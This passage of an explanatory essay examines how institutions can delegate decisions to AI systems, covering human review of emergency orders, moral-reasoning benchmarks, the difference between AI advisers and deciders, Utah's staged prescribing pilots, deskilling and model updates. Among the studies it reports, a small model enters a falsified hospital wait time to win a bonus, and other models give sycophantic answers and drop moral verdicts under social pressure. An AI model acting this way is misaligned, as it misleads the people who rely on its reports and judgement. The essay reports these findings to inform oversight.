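Finally, the rules should keep the system from taking irreversible actions on its own. SAPEA describes a way to set such limits, in which the authority defines what the system can do and what it should be allowed to do, then permits only actions that meet both conditions. Opening the spillway would be something the system can do but should not be allowed to do, so a person must give that order.

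### When seconds count

These limits may cost lives. If a dam is failing, an official who spends ten minutes reviewing a correct evacuation order may be responsible for deaths that the machine would have prevented. The objection is right about some cases, and a rough comparison can show which. Human review is worth the wait when

$$e\,c\,H>(1-e)\,D\,t.$$

Here *e* is the share of orders that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong orders that the reviewer catches, *H* is the average number of deaths a wrong order causes, *D* is the number of deaths per minute of delay when the order is right, and *t* is the length of the review in minutes.

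Suppose 5 percent of evacuation orders are wrong, a ten-minute review catches 60 percent of those, and a needless evacuation kills 0.4 people on average in road accidents. The review then prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.012 deaths per order. If each minute of delay to a needed evacuation causes 0.01 deaths on average, the review causes 0.95 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.095 deaths per order, about eight times as many as it prevents. The authority should therefore let the system send the order immediately.

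Now suppose the order is to board a foreign ship, and a mistaken boarding has a 1 percent chance of starting a conflict that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm of a mistaken boarding is 100 deaths, so the same review saves three lives per order. The ship will still be there in ten minutes, so waiting does almost no harm. This emergency, unlike the previous one, doesn't justify letting a machine act alone.

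Several of the other limits add no delay during the crisis. Granting authority in advance and rehearsing both save time. People already accept machines that decide in seconds when the task is narrow enough. An automated defibrillator reads a patient's heart rhythm and decides whether a shock would help. Nobody waits for a doctor to approve it, because the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent with each minute of delay. Manufacturers can test the device on thousands of recorded rhythms for which cardiologists know the right answer.

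The hardest cases are those in which both waiting and acting can kill within a minute. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The system had classified the returning aircraft as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system. It also found that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. But if it had been a missile, waiting might have killed the crew. They had no extra minute for review, so their best protection would have been earlier work on identifying friendly aircraft more reliably and earlier drills in which the system was sometimes wrong.

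## Moral reasoning without an agreed answer key

The British inquiry could call the Patriot crew's decision a mistake because the supposed missile turned out to be an aircraft. Many moral decisions can never be checked this way. Suppose a flood has filled a hospital with patients, and two of them need its last ventilator. Ruth is 70. The ventilator would raise her chance of survival from 10 to 70 percent, and if she survives she can expect to live another 12 years. Daniel is 40. The ventilator would raise his chance from 20 to 60 percent, and if he survives he can expect another 40 years. He also arrived an hour before her.

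| Rule | Ruth | Daniel | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 0.6 extra survivors expected | 0.4 extra survivors expected | Ruth |
| Save the most years of life | 7.2 years expected | 16 years expected | Daniel |
| Help whoever is worse off without it | 10% chance of survival | 20% chance of survival | Ruth |
| First come, first served | Arrived second | Arrived first | Daniel |
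| Draw lots | Even chance | Even chance | Either |

An AI system could supply the survival figures, and the hospital could check them by seeing whether about 70 percent of ventilated patients like Ruth live. But no later event will show which rule was right. If Ruth gets the ventilator and lives, the hospital still won't know whether Daniel should have had it. People who agree on every number can still reasonably disagree about the rule, so nobody can measure a system's moral error rate as they would a forecaster's.

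Some answers are still worse than others. Giving the ventilator to the richer patient, for example, would break all five rules. Some moral errors also show up without an answer key, such as when a system gives opposite verdicts on the same case.

### Taking a moral view on trust

A doctor who asks a specialist for a patient's chance of survival relies on someone else for a fact. If she then asks which patient to treat and believes the answer without knowing the reasons for it, she defers on a moral question. In 2009 the philosopher Sarah McGrath called this pure moral deference and noted that it seems suspicious, although people readily defer to doctors about medicine. It would be strange to hear someone say she believes eating meat is wrong because an expert told her, but has no idea why it is wrong.

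The philosopher Alison Hills argued in the same year that morality requires understanding as well as true beliefs. People who understand why an action is right can explain it and can judge similar cases for themselves. A doctor who has only been told the answer "Daniel" won't know what to do when the next two patients arrive. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) also surveys other explanations of what is wrong with moral deference, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that deferring damages a person's character.

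Defenders of moral deference reply that this only makes it second best. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that taking someone's word gives a person knowledge at most, but argues that ignoring reliable advice is no better. Some people also have good reason to doubt their own judgement. Karen Jones described a young man in a housing co-operative who had trouble noticing when applicants were sexist or racist, and sensibly took the word of housemates who were better at it. Similarly, a doctor whose close friend needs the ventilator should probably let a colleague decide who gets it.

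*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion differently. It seems odd to give up your own view for that of someone no better placed to judge, and in morality most adults are roughly each other's equals. On this explanation, a system that really was wiser than its users would deserve some deference, though it would be hard to find out that it was wiser. The young man in the co-operative could see how the applicants behaved after they moved in, but the hospital will never see a result that shows who should have had the ventilator.

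Much also depends on whether the adviser only gives a verdict or works through the question with the person asking. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when the two work through the question together. A doctor who can ask "why?" and argue back may become able to judge the next case herself. This holds whether an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons or, as Lange holds, be weighed with them.

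### Practical wisdom needs practice

In 2022, Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman raised the worry that relying on AI for moral judgements could weaken people's ability to weigh the particulars of a situation and see what to do. Aristotle called this ability *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. People acquire it by making such judgements, so a judge who follows a sentencing program, or a manager who lets software pick candidates, may slowly lose it. Eisikovits and Feldman think this loss would matter even if the software's decisions were fairer, because people value both good results and the ability to judge.

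They also raise the obvious objection that someone who would receive an unfair sentence from a human judge has little reason to accept it just to keep the judge in practice. If a future AI system were more likely than people to be right, deferring to it would spare others a lot of harm from its users' mistakes. The philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku propose a compromise in which people use their own reason as much as possible and heed a superior system's output whenever possible.

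Their compromise leaves open what to do when the two still disagree. But people can practise on cases other than the ones they have to decide. Pilots keep up their skills in simulators, and a hospital's ethics committee could likewise argue through old triage cases every month without AI. This would protect the doctors' judgement without harming patients.

### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

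Philosophy examiners can mark an essay without agreeing with its conclusion. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues applied the same idea to AI in *MoReBench* (2025). They had 53 people trained in moral philosophy write marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per dilemma, carry weights from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically damaging one. A language model then judged which criteria each tested model's reasoning met.

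The rubrics don't seem to favour one side. For 30 of the dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote good analyses that reached opposite conclusions, and their average scores were almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55.

The 14 models tested were good at avoiding harmful advice, handling 72 to 86 percent of those criteria correctly. They were weaker at explaining how conflicting considerations bear on each other, where they satisfied 27 to 65 percent. In a dilemma about an AI chess tutor, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the risk that students who relied on the tutor might think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments. Models' moral reasoning scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, so a hospital can't infer moral skill from a high score in those fields.

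Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test underrates the models. An open-ended answer leaves out many points its writer could have made, so they asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had done. On 100 of the dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the content of the human rubrics, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72 percent. Points found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those found only in the human rubrics by more than two to one, though nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the dilemma.

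They also found that 44 percent of the human criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own standard. After they had these rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent. The rewriting is open to doubt because GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models that then scored higher. A test also gets easier when its criteria become more general.

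The small models' results best show what rubric writing measures. The rubrics from four models with three to eight billion parameters captured 81 to 86 percent of the human content, nearly as much as those from the leading models. Their ordinary answers scored only 53 to 58 percent. Even weak models are therefore good at listing what matters in a dilemma, but using the list to reach a decision is harder. Zhu and Lazar accept that their evidence covers structured dilemmas, and that a model might still fail in a messier situation where it has to notice what matters for itself.

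### Good answers and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A system performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate. It is competent if it produces those outputs because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The difference matters when the situation changes, as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma showed.

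Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." Models' training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer may be memorized. Haas and colleagues want tests with unfamiliar cases, in which researchers change one detail at a time. For example, a competent system should judge lying to your husband more acceptable if you are planning his surprise party, but not if it is Monday.

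Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, showed why such tests are needed. On ordinary vignettes, which point out the morally relevant facts, models generally did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Real triage notes look more like the second test. (Lazar worked on this paper as well as on the more optimistic one.)

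Competence in this sense requires only that the right considerations determine the output, not that the model has feelings or consciousness. But a hospital would need evidence of that competence before it used a model on new kinds of cases, and May does not believe that current systems have it.

### Verdicts that change for no good reason

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added 60 irrelevant stories and pictures to three sets of moral questions. A story might describe a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the moral action. In real dilemmas, stories shifted the models' choices by 10 to 21 points on average. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't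 reliably help.

Much of this effect came from adding any story at all. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered moral choices by at most 9 points. Most of the models were very small, and GPT-4.1, the only large one, consistently shifted less. Surroundings affect people too. Earlier experiments found that they were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. But a hospital can give a distracted doctor a break, while a distracting phrase in a standard form would affect every patient whose file contained it.

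Pressure from users can also change a model's verdict. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) collected 972,000 answers from nine models to questions with two options. They told the models that experts, or most people, favoured one option, without giving any reason. On factual questions, strong pressure made the models correct 40 percent of their wrong answers and abandon 32 percent of their right ones. On moral questions, the models gave way almost equally often whether the pressure pointed towards the benchmark's answer (36.8 percent) or away from it (37.1 percent), which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness.

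The models' failure to distinguish pushes towards the benchmark's moral answers from pushes away from them may be partly a product of the test. Before any pressure, the models agreed with those answers only 50.3 percent of the time, about what coin flips would achieve. A model whose answers are unrelated to the answer key can't be expected to make that distinction, so the two rates would be about equal anyway. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6 percent, although models trained on this benchmark had done far better in 2020. That gap suggests a problem with the questions or their format.

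The experiment does show that models change moral answers merely because someone claims support for the other side. Under strong pressure, Llama 3.1 70B abandoned 10 percent of the answers that matched the key, while GPT-4o mini abandoned 68 percent. Asking the models to reason first raised the average abandonment rate from 37 to 51 percent. Telling them to judge independently cut it to 16 percent but also made them ignore helpful pressure. All nine models are older, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

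Some contradictions reveal errors whatever the right answer is. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model judged personal conflicts told from each side in turn. In 45.3 percent of conflicts, the model sided with the narrator both times. Unless neither person was at fault, at least one answer in each of these pairs must be wrong, which means at least about 23 percent of all answers were wrong. Further training made the model's verdicts steadier when the material was reordered, but the model still sided with both people in 44.0 percent of conflicts. A hospital that tested only whether a model gives the same answer when asked again would miss this fault.

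Models can judge the same scenario inconsistently even when they have to apply the same moral theory each time. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found inconsistency rates of up to 78 percent in the most extreme settings, though it used only a few scenarios.

### Why high ratings are weak evidence

People often like AI's moral advice. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters judged 200 replies to Reddit users who had asked for advice about their well-being, and scored the AI replies above even the most popular human ones.

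People's ratings of moral advice can reflect its tone as well as its soundness. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took human and AI replies that told someone on Reddit they were in the wrong. They had an AI model rewrite the replies to acknowledge the person's point of view while keeping the verdict. The 200 participants rated the rewritten human replies 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. Rewriting the AI replies added only 0.13 points, perhaps because they were already courteous. An AI system could therefore be rated much higher than a human adviser without having better moral judgement.

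A considerate tone is still worth having, since it may help people listen to criticism they would otherwise reject. But the raters usually hear only one side of a quarrel, and the person who would suffer from bad advice doesn't get to rate it. Training on raters' approval makes the problem worse because it encourages sycophancy.

People may follow AI's moral advice without weighing its arguments at all. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants decided whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice shifted their answers, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came with an argument. The interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggest that some people see AI as a moral superior. A participant who had discussed a dilemma with other people said "we are all equally informed about morality", but some who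 had discussed it with a reasoning model thought the model knew more about morality than they did.

### Adviser and critic

The evidence supports some uses of AI in moral decisions better than others. AI can act as an adviser that suggests answers and reasons before people decide, a critic that looks for faults in a view people have already reached, or a decider whose verdict takes effect without anyone's approval.

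The hospital's ethics committee could use a model as an adviser by asking it which patient each rule favours and what supporters of that rule would say. The committee needs reasons it can test and a fair account of views it may not share, but it doesn't need the model to have the right answer. It can test the reasons by changing the facts. If the model recommends Daniel because he has 40 years ahead of him, it should switch to Ruth when the committee changes 40 to 5, since the ventilator would then save an expected two years for him and 7.2 for her. Changing only his name should not change the recommendation. The committee could test the account's fairness by asking people who favour each rule whether the model described their view as they would.

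In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an AI moral adviser that applies the user's own principles. They described it as "more informed and more capable of information processing" than any human moral expert (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects that such an adviser can hardly improve people morally, because it helps them follow whatever principles they already hold, including bad ones.

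Users may be more open to a challenge than this objection assumes. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. Participants most often (40 percent of the time) wanted to consult the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The dilemmas were hypothetical, though, and disagreement is easier to welcome when no real decision depends on it.

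A model acting as a critic would see the case only after the committee had chosen a patient and written down why. Suppose the committee picks Daniel to save the most years of life. The critic might point out that the same rule would put a disabled patient with a shorter life expectancy behind a healthy one of the same age, or that last week the committee chose by order of arrival. This role makes good use of models' ability to list considerations people have missed. A bad objection wastes a few minutes, and the committee still has to understand and defend its decision, so the worries raised by Hills and by Eisikovits and Feldman are both weaker here.

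A critic is useful only if it finds real faults and doesn't give in when the committee defends itself. The hospital could test for both as the river authority did, by planting faults and raising baseless objections to what the critic says. It should also count how often the critic objects to decisions with no planted fault, because the committee will soon ignore a critic that objects to everything. Committee members may still give way to a confident objection, as most of the drone pilots did, so they should have to state which of their reasons it defeats before changing their minds.

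The public seems fairly comfortable with AI in a related role, making sure others keep to moral standards. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people's average preference for AI was 46.9 points in that role, but 34.5 when it made the moral decisions itself. Many thought AI had no ulterior motives, which is a risky assumption about a product that a company trains and sells.

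### Letting the system decide

If a model assigns a ventilator and nobody has to approve its choice, no one will notice a poor argument before the choice takes effect, so the model's verdict has to be reliable by itself. People seem to recognise this. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants rejected all three advisers in 12 percent of choices when the task was to consult one, but in 38 percent when the adviser would act on their behalf.

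A decision-maker needs at least to decide identical cases the same way. If a model picks the younger patient in 80 percent of identical cases and the older one in the rest, two identical cases will get different verdicts 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A lottery also treats identical cases differently, but it does so openly and gives both patients the same chance. When a model's choice depends on the wording of a file, patients get neither that openness nor an equal chance.

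A decision-maker must also act on its own judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) asked models which action was right for someone else, then put them in that person's position. In one scenario, a hospital would receive a bonus if its average emergency wait was under 30 minutes, and the true average was 38. OLMo-3-7B judged that the employee should report 38, but when put in her position it entered 29 in 20 of 32 trials. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, it took the action it had judged wrong.

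Llama 3.1 8B had the same fault, but three other small models showed no sign of it. One of those three, Tulu 3, started from the same pretrained Llama model and differed only in its later training, so developers can probably train the fault away. Reasoning before acting helped too, but it mainly made the models more likely to follow whatever written rule applied, even when doing so would harm someone who wasn't there.

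How models handle disagreement about values is harder to fix. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models broadly share people's average preferences about whom a driverless car should spare, but apply them almost without exception, while people's answers are mixed. If 60 percent of a country would choose Daniel and 40 percent Ruth, such a model would choose Daniel nearly every time, in every hospital that used it. This amounts to majority rule, which may be defensible, but the country should choose it knowingly.

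Models also tend to miss ambivalence. In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) described people facing 345 high-stakes dilemmas, including one over a kidney transplant, and asked models what each person would find acceptable. When the person held two conflicting values equally, the correct answer was "ambiguous". GPT-5 gave that answer 24 percent of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 51 percent, while random guessing would score 33 percent. When the person ranked one value higher, both models were right about 95 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a triage system should be able to recognise a tie, because a hospital might then want to draw lots.

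Somebody also has to decide which values go into the model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. That gave the public some say, though only in one country and on the company's terms. A hospital that serves everyone also needs democratic approval for its moral rules, because they bind people who disagree with them.

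American kidney allocation shows how this can work. For each donated kidney, a computer program ranks the patients on the waiting list, using rules that officials, doctors and patients argued about for years. A proposal in 2011 would have matched most kidneys to recipients of similar age, but the transplant network dropped it after objections that it discriminated against older people. Under the rules the network introduced in 2014, the best fifth of kidneys go first to the patients likely to live longest with them. Reasonable people still dislike parts of this compromise, but they can read the rules and campaign to change them.

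The hospital could treat its ventilators the same way. Suppose that after a public hearing it adopts a rule to save the most lives, with a lottery when the expected benefits differ by less than ten percentage points. Software can apply that rule in seconds. Ruth would get the ventilator, because it would raise her chance of survival by 60 points and Daniel's by 40. The hospital could check the forecasts behind that choice, and Daniel's family could see why he didn't get the ventilator, even if they thought the rule unjust.

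But suppose Daniel is already on the ventilator when Ruth arrives. Moving it to Ruth would save more lives on average, yet many people think withdrawing treatment from one patient to help another is worse than never starting it. If the hearing didn't settle that question, the software should leave Daniel on the ventilator and wake the doctor on call.

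## Extending trust in stages and keeping the means to withdraw it

A hospital that lets software assign its ventilators could start with the clearest cases and have a doctor approve each result. Under this procedure, known as graduated delegation, an institution begins with a narrow task, checks every decision, and checks less only when the results justify it. It also decides beforehand what would make it return to full checking.

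Setting that trigger early matters because people who depend on a system have a motive to excuse its errors. A manager who has already moved the checkers to other jobs may call a run of errors bad luck. Suppose the river authority's system errs in 4 percent of sluice-gate decisions, and the authority has agreed to resume full checking if a review of 100 decisions finds seven or more errors. Such a review will set off the trigger about 70 percent of the time if the error rate has doubled to 8 percent, and about 11 percent of the time if the rate hasn't changed. The authority should accept some false alarms because they take only some staff time, while a missed decline can flood fields.

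### Utah's acne prescriptions

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI system from the start-up Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment, with three stages of physician review. The pilot began on 5 October. *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month and every case that involved a side effect or that the system passed to a person.

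The table shows the chance that physicians will find at least one instance of an error in the cases they check, assuming they recognise it when they see it.

| Cases checked | Error affects 1 patient in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage: all 100 patients | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| First two stages: all 500 patients | Almost 100% | 99% | 39% |
| Third stage: 100 of the next 1,000 patients | 99% | 63% | 10% |

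The first stage can stop a common error before it reaches anyone. The second can find rarer errors, but only after patients have had the wrong cream for up to a week. In the third, an error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions will appear in the sample about once in every 10,000, by which time about ten patients will have been affected. Physicians also see the cases with side effects, so the sample matters most for errors that nobody complains about, such as a harmless cream for a rash that isn't acne.

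To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. With only 100 patients, the agreement figure is imprecise. A system whose true rate is 92 percent would still reach 95 out of 100 about 18 percent of the time, and one at exactly 95 percent would fall short about 38 percent of the time. An agreement rate also counts a trivial disagreement the same as a dangerous one. Utah therefore has a separate requirement for "hard stops", cases the system must never handle alone, such as patients who are pregnant or under 18. A single missed hard stop blocks the advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A severe adverse event at any stage suspends the system's authority and restores physician review of every prescription.

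Evidence from one group of patients may not hold for another. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to extend the service to 13-year-olds. Such an extension should start again at the first stage, however well the system has done with adults.

Utah learned a similar lesson from an older pilot, in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. At first the system could advance to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of fewer than two for each of the about 190 medicines it covers. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines.

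A staged rollout can also miss harm that nobody set out to measure. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the renewal pilot, partly because patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A reviewing physician may agree that a renewal is safe without learning what an appointment would have revealed. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit were scheduled for later phases.

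### Decisions that come too rarely

Acne suits this design because cases accumulate quickly and a doctor can usually correct a wrong prescription. With two serious floods a year, the river authority would need 50 years to complete the equivalent of Nolla's first stage and 250 years to reach the end of the second. A review a week later would also come too late to undo a wrong order. Utah keeps emergency and acute care out of its pilots, and its policy office is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do great harm or be hard to undo.

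A flood authority can hand recurring work to an AI system in stages. The system could first forecast water levels every day, then set the sluice gates in ordinary weather, then send evacuation notices to a single street. During real floods it could also run in "shadow mode", writing orders that staff don't send but later compare with what happened. None of this shows how the system would handle a flood larger than any before, so its powers in such a flood should stay narrow even after years of good results.

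Extending trust in stages works better for curating checkable facts, such as postal-vote deadlines, than for moral reasoning. A chatbot may get thousands of questions about deadlines in a week, and people can check its answers against the official dates. Moral decisions may be just as frequent, but 95 percent agreement with an ethics committee would show only that a model reproduces the committee's habits, good or bad.

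### Skills that fade

An institution can withdraw its trust in an AI only if it has another way to do the work. The best measurements of whether people lose a skill after using AI come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. At that rate, doctors would miss adenomas in 60 more patients per 1,000 whenever the software was unavailable. But the study wasn't randomised, so the season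 or a change in the mix of patients may explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of procedures before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no real improvement between the periods before and after AI. The six experienced doctors' results hardly changed. AI hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

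The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Allowing for chance, the Polish results fit a fall of 11 to 47 percent in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors fit anything from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise in the odds of finding a polyp. A fall of 15 or 20 percent is compatible with both, although the studies counted different growths.

AI may also improve people's skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six people are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent. Software that points out what a beginner has just missed could plausibly teach them, though it might also let an expert look less carefully.

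### How dependence lowers the standard

Lost skill also distorts the comparison between people and machines. In the earlier sluice-gate example, the authority kept its engineers because a decision cost €2,200 with them and €2,500 with the AI system. Suppose it had delegated anyway and, after some years without practice, the engineers erred in 9 percent of decisions instead of 6. Returning to the engineers would then cost 0.09 × 0.3 × €100,000 + €400 = €3,100 per decision. The AI system would look like the better choice although it hadn't improved. The authority would even keep a system that erred in 5 percent of decisions, though at the start it should have refused any with an error rate above 3.4 percent.

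To avoid this, the authority should record how well its engineers performed before it delegated the work, and keep comparing the system with that record. A fair comparison with today's staff may show which choice is better now, but not whether delegating was a mistake.

Staff and competing products disappear as well. When experienced engineers retire, the authority may see no reason to train successors, and a rival supplier that loses every contract will stop maintaining its software. Institutions also change their rules to suit the machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) argues that a machine's recommendations acquire authority through the practices of the organisations that use them. A town that gets reliable warnings twelve hours ahead might allow houses closer to the river. Those houses would still be there if the town later stopped trusting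 the system and switched it off.

### When the model changes

A pilot provides the strongest evidence about the version it tested. The Norwegian doctors all used version 2 of their software, so the trial is weaker evidence about any later version. Language models change much faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its time horizon was roughly twelve hours, compared with five for Opus 4.5. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes about half the time. Nolla's first two stages take at least twelve weeks, so a developer could replace a model before it had finished them.

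An update that makes a system more accurate can still do harm, because staff who have learned to spot the old version's mistakes may miss the new version's. Suppose the old version erred in 4 percent of cases and staff caught half of those errors, leaving uncaught errors in 2 percent of cases. If the new version errs in 3 percent of cases but staff catch only a fifth of those errors, uncaught errors rise to 2.4 percent.

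*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, allows changes to the approved methods and safety protocols only if all parties sign. Other public bodies could copy that clause and add that replacing the underlying model always counts as a change.

Re-testing can be quicker than the original test. The authority could run both versions on 2,000 stored cases. If they give the same output in 1,900, staff need to judge only the other 100, because identical outputs can't change the error rate. Some of the stored cases should be new to the supplier, so that it can't have trained the model on them. Staff should also face a few planted errors of the new kind. The new version would then start again under full checking while the old one stays available. If a security fix can't wait for the tests, the authority can install it at once and check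 every decision until they are done.

### Keeping a way out

Staff keep their skills by using them. Besides running emergency drills, the authority could have engineers make one in ten ordinary sluice-gate decisions without seeing the system's advice. It could then compare their error rate with their past record, since engineers whose practice isn't scored may stay confident while losing skill. If the error rate rises, they need to do more of the work themselves.

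A society that wants to be able to withdraw its trust in an AI also has to keep the human jobs it would fall back on. Utah requires the companies in its prescribing pilots to employ licensed physicians, and patients can ask for one at any time. But if most acne patients stop visiting dermatologists and a rural practice closes, the physicians Nolla employs won't replace it, because they would leave if the company did. The state would need to track how many independent doctors remain as well as how the software performs.

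A second supplier needs regular work, perhaps a fifth of the decisions, or it will have no trained staff or current product when the authority needs it. It should build on a different developer's model, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that both suppliers fail together. The authority should own its records, including what the system received, what it recommended, what people decided and what happened next. Without them, the authority can't test a replacement on past cases, and a supplier that holds the only copy can charge heavily for it.

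These preparations cost money every year and may never prove useful. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the authority will have to abandon its system, and that this would cost €4 million more if it were unprepared. The preparations are then worth up to €200,000 a year, enough to employ a few engineers.

Contracts can make withdrawal the default. Utah's agreements run for at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of a year each, and the state can end an agreement at any time for any reason. The burden of proof therefore falls on the company that wants to continue rather than on the regulator.

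### Whether stages are too slow

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow tenfold during a 12-month pilot and about a thousandfold over the three years Utah allows with both extensions. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though the horizons themselves were less certain.

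People who think staged trust is too slow can argue that a pilot will always approve a model that has already been replaced, and that patients who can't get an appointment go without treatment in the meantime. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing that Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests between January and September. Waiting may also let less careful hospitals set the standard, because they gain patients and experience by adopting AI first.

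Defenders of stages answer that fast progress shortens every track record. If models change every few months, nobody has time to learn one version's faults before the next arrives, and an institution that adopts each version at once can spread a new fault to everyone it serves. A time horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, but if the chance of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a model with that horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Three more doublings would raise that to about three hours in less than a year, so this limit is a reason to delay trust rather than refuse it.

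Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time based largely on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how soon a model could run an evacuation or settle a moral dispute.

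Some arithmetic shows when each side is right. Suppose a new hospital system would prevent 20 deaths a month if it works as hoped, but would cause 50 a month if it has a hidden fault. The hospitals could adopt it everywhere at once for a year. Or they could try it on a tenth of patients for three months, which would reveal any fault, and then adopt it everywhere only if it works. If the chance that it works is *p*, the expected number of lives saved in the first year is

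$$12\,(70p-50)\ \text{at once},\qquad 0.3\,(70p-50)+180p\ \text{in stages}.$$

If the system has a 70 percent chance of working, adopting it at once loses 12 lives on average, while the staged approach saves about 126. Adopting it at once is better only if the hospitals are already more than about 92 percent sure that it works. Critics who count the lives lost to delay usually assume that the system works, which the trial is meant to test.

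The critics are right that much of the delay is avoidable. Institutions can move to the next stage after a set number of cases rather than weeks, pool their results, and test the next model in shadow mode while the current one is in use. These measures won't help with the largest floods, because no three-month trial would reveal a fault that appears only in them.

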